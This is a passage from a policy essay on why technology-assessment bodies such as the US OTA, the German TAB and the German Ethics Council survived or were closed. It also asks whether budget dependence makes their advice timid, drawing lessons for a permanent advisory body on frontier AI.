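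The OTA is a counterexample to much of this explanation. Like the TAB, it offered options, used outside researchers and needed support from more than one party. These features may help an office do good work, but they did not save the OTA when a new majority wanted to make a symbolic cut.

Every group in the Bundestag can propose topics to the TAB, so more politicians have a personal reason to keep it than had one to keep the OTA. The TAB's operator has a five-year contract, while the OTA needed new money from Congress every year. Germany has also had no equivalent of the 1994 congressional election, whose winners had promised to shrink the legislature itself.

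A broad set of clients seems the most promising of these explanations. The Congressional Research Service, which serves every member of Congress, lost about 13 per cent of its staff between 1994 and 1996 but survived. The Danish board's fate also fits, because most of its wide circle of supporters had no vote on its budget.

The German Ethics Council fits this pattern less well. The Bundestag seldom asks it for an opinion, and its reports have annoyed people in several parties, yet it has existed since 2008. It may survive because parliament and government each propose half its members, so both would lose some influence by closing it. A body may therefore last without many clients if those who could close it have another reason to keep it. With so few cases, chance could also explain a good deal. If the OTA had survived the close votes of 1995, people might now cite its balanced board as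 the reason.

### Does the need to survive make advice timid?

An office that depends on politicians for money has a reason to avoid annoying them. In 2012 the Congressional Research Service withdrew a study that had found no link between tax cuts for the highest earners and economic growth, after Senate Republicans objected, according to CSRL. It published an updated version later that year, but its other analysts had seen that an unwelcome finding could get a study withdrawn. A former researcher at the service complained that pressure from an increasingly partisan Congress had limited how frankly he could write.

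The OTA took more risks, most visibly in its studies of missile defence. But if Congress closed it mainly for symbolic reasons, more cautious reports would probably not have saved it. An office that softens its findings to protect its budget may lose its credibility and then its funding.

Timidity is harder to detect in the choice of subject. The Act required the OTA to give "early indications" of what technology might do, but the office generally had to wait for a senior politician to take an interest. The TAB has a similar problem, because any party can block a topic that would embarrass it. An office can report accurately on everything it studies and still never examine the most awkward question about frontier AI.

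Members of temporary commissions have no budget to defend, but they still have careers to protect. An executive whose company sells to the defence department may be as careful with its officials as any permanent analyst. Some members also continue their work after their commission closes. After the National Security Commission on AI closed, Schmidt, his vice-chair Robert Work and its executive director founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Winters calls a privatised version of the commission. A Schmidt fund pays for it. They could keep promoting their ideas without asking Congress for money, but they now depended on a donor with investments in the industry.

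A member's freedom seems to depend more on what they stand to lose than on whether their body is permanent. A retired judge, for example, can speak freely on a permanent or a temporary body. In the German Ethics Council, members in their second term cannot be reappointed, so they have no reason to please whoever proposed them. A permanent body on frontier AI could give its members this freedom from the start by appointing them all for a single, longer term. Its staff would still be more exposed to pressure, because their jobs depend on the body. A budget that covered several years would let them publish an unwelcome finding about a powerful company without facing a vote on their funding a few months later.
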